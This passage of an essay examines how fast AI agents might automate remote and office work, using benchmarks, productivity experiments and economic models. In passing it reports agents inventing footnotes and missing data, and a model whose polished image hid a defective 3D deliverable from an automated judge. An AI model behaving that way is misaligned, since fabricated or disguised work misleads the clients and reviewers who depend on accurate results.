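If this spreads, agents will already be doing much of the work when a drop-in worker arrives, so the jump will be smaller. The job it was meant to fill may also have disappeared by then, with some of its tasks automated and the rest merged into other jobs. However, freelance work is unusually easy to reorganize, since every contract starts from scratch. Aschenbrenner's jump is much more likely at a large insurer with 30-year-old systems and fixed job descriptions.

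His argument also needs the drop-in worker to arrive in many jobs at about the same time. If bookkeeping is automated two years before architecture, each occupation could change abruptly while the economy as a whole changes more gradually. Firms would also still have to decide what the system may access and sign, and who is liable for its mistakes. Sudden change within particular occupations therefore seems more plausible than sudden change everywhere.

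### What automating all remote work would do to output

Epoch AI has estimated how much more the United States would produce if AI systems could do all remote work, meaning work that people can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in the O\*NET catalogue, and the model labelled about 34% of them remote. The five most important tasks are all remote in only about 13% of occupations, so automating every remote task would partly automate many jobs but fully automate relatively few.

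The estimate treats output $Y$ as the product of two kinds of labor, remote workers $R$ (human or digital) and everyone else $N$:

$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$A$ is technology, $\alpha$ is the weight of remote work, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily remote work and other labor can replace each other. If $\sigma$ is below 1, remote work gets so cheap that its share of the economy shrinks, as agriculture's did, and the shortage of other labor limits growth. If $\sigma$ is above 1, remote work's share grows.

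Epoch AI assumes that the number of remote workers rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers in data centers. It also assumes that half of the people these digital workers displace move to non-remote work. Output then roughly doubles with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10, which Epoch AI considers more realistic.

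Most of the disagreement one could have with this estimate is about $\sigma$. To see how much depends on it, set $R$ and $N$ to 1 today and $\alpha$ to 0.34, and let $N$ grow by about a quarter as displaced workers move over. The formula then gives these multiples of today's output:

| Elasticity | 100 times as many remote workers | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
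| 4 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 |

At 0.5, digital workers added beyond the first hundredfold increase contribute almost nothing. Close to half of the gain comes from people changing jobs, and without them output would rise by only about 50%. At 4 and above, output grows almost in proportion to the number of digital workers, and the formula gives numbers far beyond the tenfold expansion that Epoch AI thinks is probable. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a hundredfold expansion.

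Epoch AI bases its case for a high elasticity partly on the pandemic. About a third of American workers started working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving the labor force. Studies of skilled and unskilled labor, which Epoch AI uses as a stand-in for remote and non-remote work, suggest an elasticity of around 4 after correcting for publication bias. The figure of 0.5 comes from food and other goods, which are among the hardest things to substitute.

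The pandemic evidence is weaker than it looks, because it showed only that people could do many of their existing tasks from home, not that the economy could use a hundred times as much design and accounting for each building site or hospital ward. Epoch AI concedes that there may have been more remote work than anyone thought, but replies that automating it would then have a large effect anyway. That is right, but the size of the effect could vary widely. If half of all work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output would triple.

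The formula also leaves out machines, buildings and energy, all of which could limit growth. Epoch AI's assumption that doubling all inputs only doubles output could instead understate growth, if larger economies innovate faster. The calculation also assumes that digital workers can already do every remote task.

### The Remote Labor Index

To find out how far away that world is, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents whole freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid a person to do. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and kept 43 that suited a standardized test. They hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and reviewing everything several times, they had 240 projects in 23 categories,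 including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product models, video games and data analysis.

Each project consists of the brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished result. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours.

Three human evaluators compared each agent's result with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each result and agreed 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's.

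At the release in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 the professionals had charged. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. In one typical failure, an agent produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best on sound editing, logos, short reports and interactive charts.

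By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had reported an initial figure of 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The sixfold rise in under a year didn't come entirely from better models. The new tests gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized its work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center didn't rerun the old models under these conditions, so how much the models alone contributed is unknown.

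The Center limited Fable 5 to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted result would have cost about $950, more than the $633 that professionals charged on average. The real cost was lower, because the Center set the limit so that most runs would stay under it. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the 16 good results among 100.

Finding them is hard. The Center built an automated judge from a frontier agent and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was meant to show was crude and misshapen. A reviewer would have to open the 3D model to notice. In the delegation rule, hidden flaws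 like this raise $m$, the chance that a check misses a bad result, just as the results become good enough to tempt people to use them.

These results also make it harder to draw conclusions from time horizons. The curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives a 58% chance of success on an 11.5-hour task, more than three times Fable 5's success rate across these projects. The Center found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center therefore declined to calculate a horizon for these projects.

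### Upwork's simpler jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported far higher numbers for jobs from the same marketplace. The researchers, who work at Upwork, selected 322 completed jobs with a fixed price, a single deliverable and clear requirements. Freelance experts discarded any job that would have required substantial follow-up questions. An expert wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each remaining job, and an agent counted as completing the job only if it met every criterion marked critical or important.

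Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs on its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. The agents had no web access and few tools, so better-equipped ones would probably have completed more.

GPT-5 took both tests and scored only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, despite having more tools there. One reason for the difference is that Upwork's jobs were deliberately simple. Another is that Yi and colleagues asked for objective criteria that take a minute or two to verify, such as a word count or the right columns in a spreadsheet, and told the expert evaluators to ignore quality beyond them. A reasonable client might well reject work that meets every criterion. The description of the procedure also lists the criteria among the agent's inputs, an advantage few freelancers get.

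When an agent failed, an expert explained what was wrong and the agent tried again. This raised the totals to 51.2% for Claude, 32.3% for Gemini and 33.5% for GPT-5. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the advice, because no agent got a second try without it. People Managing People reports that the runs with human feedback took 14.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the agent alone.

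Yi and colleagues propose a simple way to decide whether such help is worth paying for. If a job is worth $V$ to the client, and a method succeeds with probability $s$ at cost $c$, its expected net value is $sV - c$. Setting this equal for two methods, with the better one costing $c_H$ and succeeding at rate $s_H$, gives the break-even value:

$$V^{*} = \frac{c_H - c_L}{s_H - s_L}$$

For instance, if the expert's feedback added $20 to the cost of Claude's attempt, it would be worth paying for on jobs worth more than about $175. The formula leaves out the damage a bad result can do. Including it would make human help worthwhile on cheaper jobs too.

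Results varied widely between fields. Claude completed 68% of the web and software jobs on its own but only 21% of the administrative ones, and the other two models completed 6% of those. Many firms would expect to automate administrative work first. But each category has few jobs, and Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often evaluators would disagree, so the ranking of fields with similar results may not be reliable.

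### Why GDPval scores ran ahead

OpenAI's GDPval is a set of realistic job tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts on them. But the same model completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmarks have to be quick and easy to run, which favors clean tasks with a clear end, while real work is messier. To illustrate this, one of its researchers tried to get agents from early 2026 to do three tasks from the researcher's own job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

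One task was to rebuild an interactive website for a complicated economic model, which the researcher thought would take a person several days. Claude Code produced a working site, but its predictions were badly wrong. Another task was to write a newsletter article from data the researcher supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 40 comments over two rounds and fixed some problems, but new ones appeared, and the researcher would have preferred to start over. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text. The other copied it but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

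In February, the researcher estimated a 5% or 10% chance that AI would be able to do each task by the end of 2026, and expected the chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. These are one person's guesses about three tasks, made after fairly little effort to get the best out of the agents. Even if agents could do all three tasks, the job wouldn't end, because the work would shift to whatever they still couldn't do. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

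Epoch AI also argues that GDPval must be missing something because AI has had little effect on the economy so far. That argument is less convincing, because firms' slowness to reorganize would produce the same pattern even if the benchmark were perfect. Aschenbrenner predicted this pattern for systems short of a drop-in worker. Agents' low scores on the Remote Labor Index are better evidence that GDPval is missing something, since those scores don't depend on firms adopting AI.

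But the two tests also cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their own index has much more design, video, audio and 3D modeling, which agents find difficult to inspect and correct. Agents' poor results in animation are weak evidence of how they would do in accounting. The month-end close is probably closer to GDPval in subject matter, so an automation rate of 16% may be too pessimistic for it, though GDPval may be too optimistic because the accountant doesn't start with a complete brief.

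### What the tests leave out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, or teamwork, such as project management. They also excluded physical work, work whose results take time to show, such as raising a website's search ranking, and software that evaluators couldn't inspect in a browser. They warn that an agent could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

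Yi and colleagues left out hourly contracts and multi-stage projects, where clients negotiate, change their minds and ask for progress reports. Their criteria also don't cover taste and communication, which affect whether a client accepts the work. According to People Managing People, Upwork itself says the complex and open-ended jobs it excluded make up the vast majority of work on its platform. Yi and colleagues object that many tests like GDPval require a single deliverable and leave out the workflow around it.

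In all three tests, the agent starts with a finished description of the work and doesn't stay in the same job long enough to show whether it learns its way around. A test resembling a drop-in worker's first months would give an agent access to the accountant's login and colleagues, have it work through several closes in a row, and record how often someone had to step in. The current tests provide some evidence of how well an agent would match invoices or write up departures from the budget, but they don't cover the work of getting missing facts from colleagues, which takes the accountant three hours.

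## Knowledge that organizations do not write down

The accountant has to ask colleagues for facts that aren't in any file. She also relies on many that she no longer has to ask about. She knows that the warehouse sends its receipts late, that the landlord's invoice covers two departments, and which departures from the budget her manager will want explained. An agent that takes over closing the books starts without this knowledge.

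This suggests an argument against using task horizons to predict the automation of jobs:

1. Doing a job well takes knowledge that is specific to the firm.
2. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down.
3. An agent starts each task without it.
4. Horizons come from self-contained tasks that don't require it, so they overstate what agents can do in a job.

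The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. They can recognize a face, for example, without being able to explain how. In 2014, the economist David Autor called this "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why some work had not been automated. Programmers could automate payroll because they could state its rules, but nobody could state the rules for writing a persuasive paragraph.

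Language models have partly overcome that obstacle because they can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. Much of what the accountant knows is tacit only in the sense that it is unwritten. She could explain the landlord's invoice in one sentence, but nobody has asked her to write it down, and a model can't have learned it from public text because it is true of only one company. Her sense of what her manager will accept is closer to what Polanyi meant, because she might struggle to explain it even if asked.

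### What an insider's head start is worth

METR compared outside contractors with the maintainers of its own code, which gives some idea of how much unwritten knowledge matters. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from an internal repository and split one in two, making six. They had times from both groups for four of the six.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
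|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 93 min |
| Half of the issue that was split | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

The contractor's attempt at the second issue still needed changes before the maintainers could use it, so the true ratio there is probably higher.

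The three 2024 models that Kwa and colleagues tried on these issues (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. In 30 attempts, none of them added the comments to the ten files. But the contractors often had trouble because they didn't know the project's tools and techniques, while the models knew those and struggled with the wider context of the codebase. The match between the models' results and the contractors' times may therefore be partly a coincidence, and it might not hold for newer models.

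What an insider already knows also changes which tasks are worth delegating. The curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives a 91% chance of success on a 93-minute task. A contractor could therefore spend up to 85 minutes briefing the agent and checking its work and still save time. For a maintainer who can do the task in five minutes, the limit is about four and a half. The maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess each attempt, which would leave about a minute for the briefing, though they took less time on easy issues.

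If a newcomer takes $k$ times as long as an insider, and $t$ is still the newcomer's time, the delegation rule for the insider becomes

$$B + C < \frac{p(t)\,t}{k}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the most time one attempt can save falls from $h$ to $h/k$. For a 16-hour horizon, that is 3.2 hours if $k$ is 5 and 53 minutes if $k$ is 18.

However, $k$ probably shrinks as tasks get longer. In the table, the contractors' extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes, whether the maintainer needed five minutes or 20. We would expect this if newcomers spend most of the extra time getting oriented, and that takes about as long for any task. If it takes 80 minutes, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an insider 14 hours and 40 minutes, and the correction would almost disappear.

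Four small issues can't establish this, and longer tasks usually require learning more of the codebase. But Kwa and colleagues noticed a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to public code. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours learning the code, and they were shorter than contractors' times mainly on the easiest tasks. Converting a 16-hour horizon into one to three hours of an insider's time is therefore probably too large a correction, though a large correction seems right for five-minute fixes.

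Even a constant ratio between 5 and 18 would only delay automation, by roughly nine to 17 months at the recent pace. This assumes that a newcomer can work out the missing knowledge given enough time. The contractors mostly could, because they had the code in front of them. The accountant's files don't contain her manager's preferences, so even after studying the files for a month, an agent would have to ask which departures from the budget need explaining.

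### Experienced developers with AI tools

METR also tested whether AI helps people who already have the inside knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks that took two hours on average. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

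Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The tools are now long out of date, so the 19% is mainly of historical interest, but its causes may have lasted longer. Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Two were the developers' familiarity with their projects and the AI's lack of their tacit knowledge. The others were excessive optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the projects, and the AI's unreliable output.

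AI slowed developers down more on tasks where they rated their own experience highly or needed little reference material, though the study was too small for confident conclusions about these subgroups. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it edited the wrong place. Another knew that a line of code had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, but found it very hard to give the model that kind of context.

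The same developers found AI useful in areas that were new to them. One estimated that it had saved him three hours on a feature of the version-control system Git that he had never used. Another learned from Cursor about a function in his own project he hadn't known about. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and an agent can search all of them faster than any maintainer. Software is a favorable case for agents in this respect because so much of the work is recorded in files, whereas an accountant's ledger seldom records the reasons for her decisions.

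In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

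METR thinks developers probably gained more than this, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore considers the data very weak evidence about how much the effect of AI has grown. It is also cautious about developers' reports of very large gains, since developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

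The returning developers appeared to benefit more than the new ones, but the estimates are too imprecise for the difference to mean much. If missing inside knowledge were still the main obstacle, one might expect the opposite, because some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature.

Neither experiment varied how much the AI knew about a project, so they can't show how far memory or company documents would close the gap. A direct test would compare an agent's results on the same kinds of issues when it has only the code and when it also has the project's past discussions, its own notes from earlier issues and a maintainer who answers questions. If the agent's results with this extra help matched the maintainers' times instead of the contractors', missing knowledge would explain most of the gap.

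### Can agents learn on the job?

New employees also lack inside knowledge, but they pick it up. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel argues that models can't replace employees mainly because they can't do this. He had spent over 100 hours building tools from language models for his show. The tools tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and helped write essays, all short, self-contained language tasks. He rates their work five out of ten.

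Patel is more bothered that AI models don't improve. His human editors have become extremely good by noticing many small things about what the audience likes and what excites him. Researchers call this ability to keep learning from experience continual learning. To show why written instructions are a poor substitute, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes get.

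Patel grants that models learn within a session. If he rewrites several of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one improve, but the model loses what it learned about his taste when the session ends. He estimates that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts. He gives the same odds that by 2032 an AI will learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. So he thinks learning on the job is considerably harder than completing a week-long project like the taxes.

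Longer horizons alone don't resolve this objection. If an agent could complete a 1,000-hour project but then forgot everything about the firm, its manager would have to brief it again for every new project.

The simplest remedy is to let the agent keep notes, or to have it read more of the firm's records at the start of each task. Patel expects this to be brittle outside software. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. This example is less convincing than the saxophone example, because someone had put the reason into words, and an agent that could search the full record would have a good chance of finding it. Notes help much less when a manager rejects a report because it "doesn't feel right" and can't explain further.

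A firm could also train the model itself on its records and corrections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that fairly simple training would probably solve the problems with Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had made it easy to use. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Models could learn the same way, but they judge their own work less reliably and need more examples for each lesson. He sees both as differences of degree and expects them to shrink. He also thinks better learning may well develop from what models already do within a session.

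A writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, suggests that flexible learning might begin with developers adding a round of training every week, and later every day, using more and more data from agents' work. He gives it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028 because he expects automated coding to have sped up AI research by then.

How well training would work depends on how much data a job produces. A translation agency may have thousands of texts with an editor's corrections, but an accountant closes the books only 12 times a year, and an unusual lease may come up once. Because models need many examples, they would have the most trouble learning the knowledge that is hardest to find in the records.

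Greenblatt's other objection, from June 2025, holds up less well. He argued that agents usually failed for reasons other than a lack of learning. In software, he said, they couldn't yet match people given three hours for a task, typically because they got confused or handled agentic work poorly. METR's 50% horizon has since reached about 16 hours, so those weaknesses matter less now. Gaps in what agents know about the firm probably cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

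If models become able to learn on the job, they will have an advantage over employees. Patel points out that copies of a model could pool what they learn, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks it might quickly become superintelligent even without further improvements to its algorithms. Greenblatt notes that this could take longer if such learning needs a lot of computing power. Competition also limits pooling, because a firm won't want an agent to pass on its prices and customer history to rivals. Pooling is much easier within one company, where an agent would have to learn about the landlord's invoice only once.

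### A new hire and an agent after six months

Suppose closing a company's books each month depends on 60 unwritten facts, five of which are new each month. Whenever the person or agent doing the work doesn't know one, a colleague spends ten minutes explaining it or correcting the result. A new hire takes up ten hours of her colleagues' time in her first month. By the sixth month she knows everything except the five new facts, which take up 50 minutes of their time.

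An agent without memory needs ten hours of help from colleagues every month, at ten minutes for each of 60 facts. Suppose instead that the agent keeps notes, and can write down and use four fifths of the facts. In the sixth month, colleagues have to help again with the 12 facts that it can't record in a usable form, and with four new ones that will go into the notes, which takes two hours and 40 minutes.

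The last two rows of the table cover a hypothetical group of ten subsidiaries whose accounts depend on the same 60 facts. Each subsidiary either hires its own accountant or uses its own copy of the agent, and the copies share their notes.

| Colleagues' time | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| One new hire | 10 h | 50 min |
| One agent without memory | 10 h | 10 h |
| One agent with notes | 10 h | 2 h 40 min |
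| Ten new hires | 100 h | 8 h 20 min |
| Ten agents with shared notes | 28 h | 20 h 40 min |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the dispute about memory matters. If the agent takes over 16 of the 24 hours of the close but needs ten hours of explanations, it saves six hours, not counting the time spent checking its work. With notes, it saves 13 hours and 20 minutes. Shared notes give the ten agents a large advantage at the start, but by the sixth month the employees need less help than the agents, because each employee has also learned the facts that don't fit into notes. When an employee leaves, her replacement needs another ten hours of explanations, while the agents keep their notes.

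Most of this depends on the share of facts that the agent can't retain. If that share is $r$, one agent with notes costs its colleagues

$$10 \times \left[60r + 5(1-r)\right] \text{ minutes}$$

in the sixth month. At $r = 0$, it does as well as the new hire. At $r = 0.5$, it takes up almost five and a half hours. In these terms, Patel expects $r$ to stay high in most office work for years, while Greenblatt expects better training to reduce it.

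The example favors the agent because it assumes that someone notices every missing fact. A new hire who sees that her predecessor always split the landlord's invoice may suspect a reason and ask. Agents have often filled such gaps with invented data instead. The firm then bears the consequences of the error, and because nobody corrects the agent, the missing fact never gets into the notes.

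## Coordination and judgment in real jobs

An agent that had learned and remembered all 60 unwritten facts about the company would still depend on colleagues who send receipts late and suppliers who dispute invoices. It would also have to make decisions that nobody can check until much later, if ever. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks and require dealing with other people, unlike most of the self-contained tasks used to measure the time horizon.

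### Ten linked steps

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a simple model of work in which every step matters. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If $q_i$ is the probability that step $i$ goes right, and $B$ is the value of the product when all $n$ steps do, the core of the O-ring production function is

$$Y = B\, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

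If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is 90%, and at 80% it is 11%. By contrast, a translator who botches one text in ten still gives her clients nine good ones.

The model also explains why automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor, who argues that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps gain value.

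Suppose a person does the last of the ten steps and can raise its success rate from 95% to 100% by taking more care. If each of the other nine steps succeeds 95% of the time, her care raises the chance of a good product by 3.2 percentage points. If machines have raised the success rate of each of those nine steps to 99%, the same care adds 4.6 points, so it is worth 45% more. But if a firm hands the nine steps to agents that succeed at each one 80% of the time, her care adds less than one point, because something else has usually gone wrong already.

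The month-end close is partly an O-ring job. One wrong total can spoil the report to the bank, but the accountant can correct a wrong depreciation entry the following month. The O-ring model applies less to a job when people can repair more of its mistakes.

### What she does with the time she saves

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, extended Kremer's model so that a worker divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

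For example, suppose a job has three steps whose qualities multiply, and the quality of each step grows with the square root of the time a worker spends on it. When she does all three, the quality of each is 1. If a machine takes over one step, she has 50% more time for each of the other two, and their combined quality rises to 1.5. If it takes over two, the quality of the last step rises to 1.73.

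| Steps the machine does | Output if machine quality is 0.7 | Output if it is 1 | Output if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Two | 0.85 | 1.73 | 3.90 |
| All three | 0.34 | 1 | 3.38 |

A machine is worth using for one step of a job even if it does worse work than the worker does. If the machine is exactly as good as she was when she did the whole job, output is highest when she keeps one step. To replace her on that step without lowering output, the machine would have to be 73% better than that, because she can now spend all day on it.

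But a firm also has to consider wages. With a machine quality of 1, keeping the worker adds 0.73 to output, and if that is worth less than her wage, the firm does better without her. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income, but this depends on whether the last step is valuable and few other people can do it.

The same example shows why automation can come in jumps. Suppose the machine's quality is 1.5 and each step it takes over costs the firm 1.4 units of output. Automating one step leaves 0.85 units, less than the firm had before, but automating two leaves 1.10. The firm should therefore automate two steps or none, even though the machine is equally good at every step.

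*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the order of the steps. A firm gains more from automating a step if an agent can also do the steps next to it, because the agent can carry out the whole block without stopping. Suppose four consecutive tasks take a worker an hour each, and every handover to an agent takes half an hour of briefing and checking. If the agent succeeds at each task 90% of the time, handing over the tasks one by one saves 1.6 hours on average. Handing them over as a block saves 2.1 hours, even though the worker must redo all four if any one fails.

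The block is worthwhile only if the agent's success rate is above about 81% per task. Below that, a ten-point increase in reliability saves the worker 24 minutes, while going from 80% to 90% crosses the threshold and saves her 55. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* suggests that such thresholds could help explain why new technologies often take years to raise productivity. They also mean that two jobs with the same share of automatable tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are to automate. If the accountant has to phone the warehouse between every two tasks, she can never hand the agent a block of them.

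### Which jobs come apart

Whether a firm can leave a worker with only the last step depends on how easily it can separate that step from the others. The economist Luis Garicano and his co-authors distinguish weak bundles of tasks, which a firm can divide with little loss, from strong ones, which are done much better when one person does every task. A firm can give AI some of the tasks in a weak bundle and narrow the worker's job to the rest, but when the bundle is strong, the worker keeps the whole job and AI helps her do it.

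Some tasks in the accountant's close are easier to separate than others. Invoice matching is easy to separate from the rest because it produces a file that anyone can use. Explaining departures from the budget is harder to separate from estimating unbilled costs, because managers will ask how she arrived at the estimates.

Suppose a firm has ten accountants who each spend 24 hours on the close, and agents take over 16 of each accountant's hours, leaving eight. If the bundle is weak, the firm can give all 80 remaining hours to one person, who could do them in half a month, and the other nine would no longer work on the close. If the bundle is strong, because each set of accounts needs someone who knows that part of the business, all ten keep their eight hours. The agents have the same abilities in both cases, so we can't tell from their task horizon which case applies.

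Automating part of a job raises the value of the rest when a mistake in any part spoils the result, the remaining work is hard to split off, and few people can do it. Automation tends to eliminate the job when the firm can pool the remaining work or give it to lower-paid workers. The effect also depends on demand, since a firm may want more accounting when accounting gets cheaper.

These effects make it hard to generalize from workplace experiments with AI. If AI takes over invoice matching, the accountants who were worst at it gain most. Whether the gap between good and bad accountants then narrows depends on whether the same people are also bad at explaining the budget. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's model to workers who do two tasks each. When workers' outputs multiply, firms with strong workers gain most from hiring more of them. Skills can then be correlated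 differently within one firm than across the whole workforce, so the measured effect on inequality may differ between an experiment in one department and one that covers a sector.

### Bargaining, trust and answering for the result

Some steps in a job depend on other people with their own interests. To settle a disputed invoice, an accountant has to guess what the supplier will accept and whether winning a small concession now will hurt goodwill next year. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a model of what an adversary would do. Its open-ended challenges included hacking METR's own infrastructure, which is more adversarial than settling an invoice, but both tasks require predicting how someone else will react.

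People who rely on an agent also need it to behave consistently. ShellBench tests this with personal errands involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

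About 10% of the attempts that produced a correct result also violated at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect payments 40.3% of the time. Missing the school pickup is a small example of a coordination failure, because an agent can do its own task correctly and still disrupt someone else's day.

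The O-ring arithmetic also applies over time when a job repeats. An agent that closes the books correctly 95% of the time has only a 54% chance of getting all 12 monthly closes right in a year. A company that wants a 90% chance of 12 correct closes needs a monthly success rate above 99%.

Someone also has to answer for the result. When the accountant signs off on the figures, she puts her job and perhaps her license at risk, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives the bank someone to hold responsible. An agent has no job or license to lose, but its developer or the firm using it could accept liability instead, as firms already do for their software and subcontractors.

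Insuring against mistakes needn't be expensive. If one monthly close in 100 contains an error that takes 400 hours to clean up, the premium would have to cover at least four hours of work a month, much less than the 16 hours the agent takes over. It is harder to know that the rate is one in 100. An insurer that has seen 300 closes without a serious error can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Collecting 300 closes would take a year of monthly closes from 25 companies, and agents are improving so quickly that by then the companies will probably be using a newer model with a different error rate.

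Alternatively, a person can sign for work that agents did. If signing off takes two hours per close, one accountant could answer for 80 closes a month. But signing off is part of a strong bundle. She can do it in two hours partly because she did the other 22 hours of work herself. If she needs eight hours to understand an agent's work well enough to risk her license on it, she can answer for only 20 closes. Accountability therefore limits how much work one person can oversee, and agents could relax that limit by making their work easier to check. It becomes an absolute barrier only where the law requires a human signature.

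### Can agents coordinate with each other?

Much of the coordination in an office exists because the workers are human. If the warehouse also used an agent, the accountant's agent could request a missing receipt at midnight and receive it seconds later. Copies of the same model can share files and instructions without meetings, and the firm can reorganize jobs so that agents get long blocks of work while people handle suppliers. This argument is strong for coordination inside one company but weaker for dealings with a supplier or a bank, whose agent will pursue different interests.

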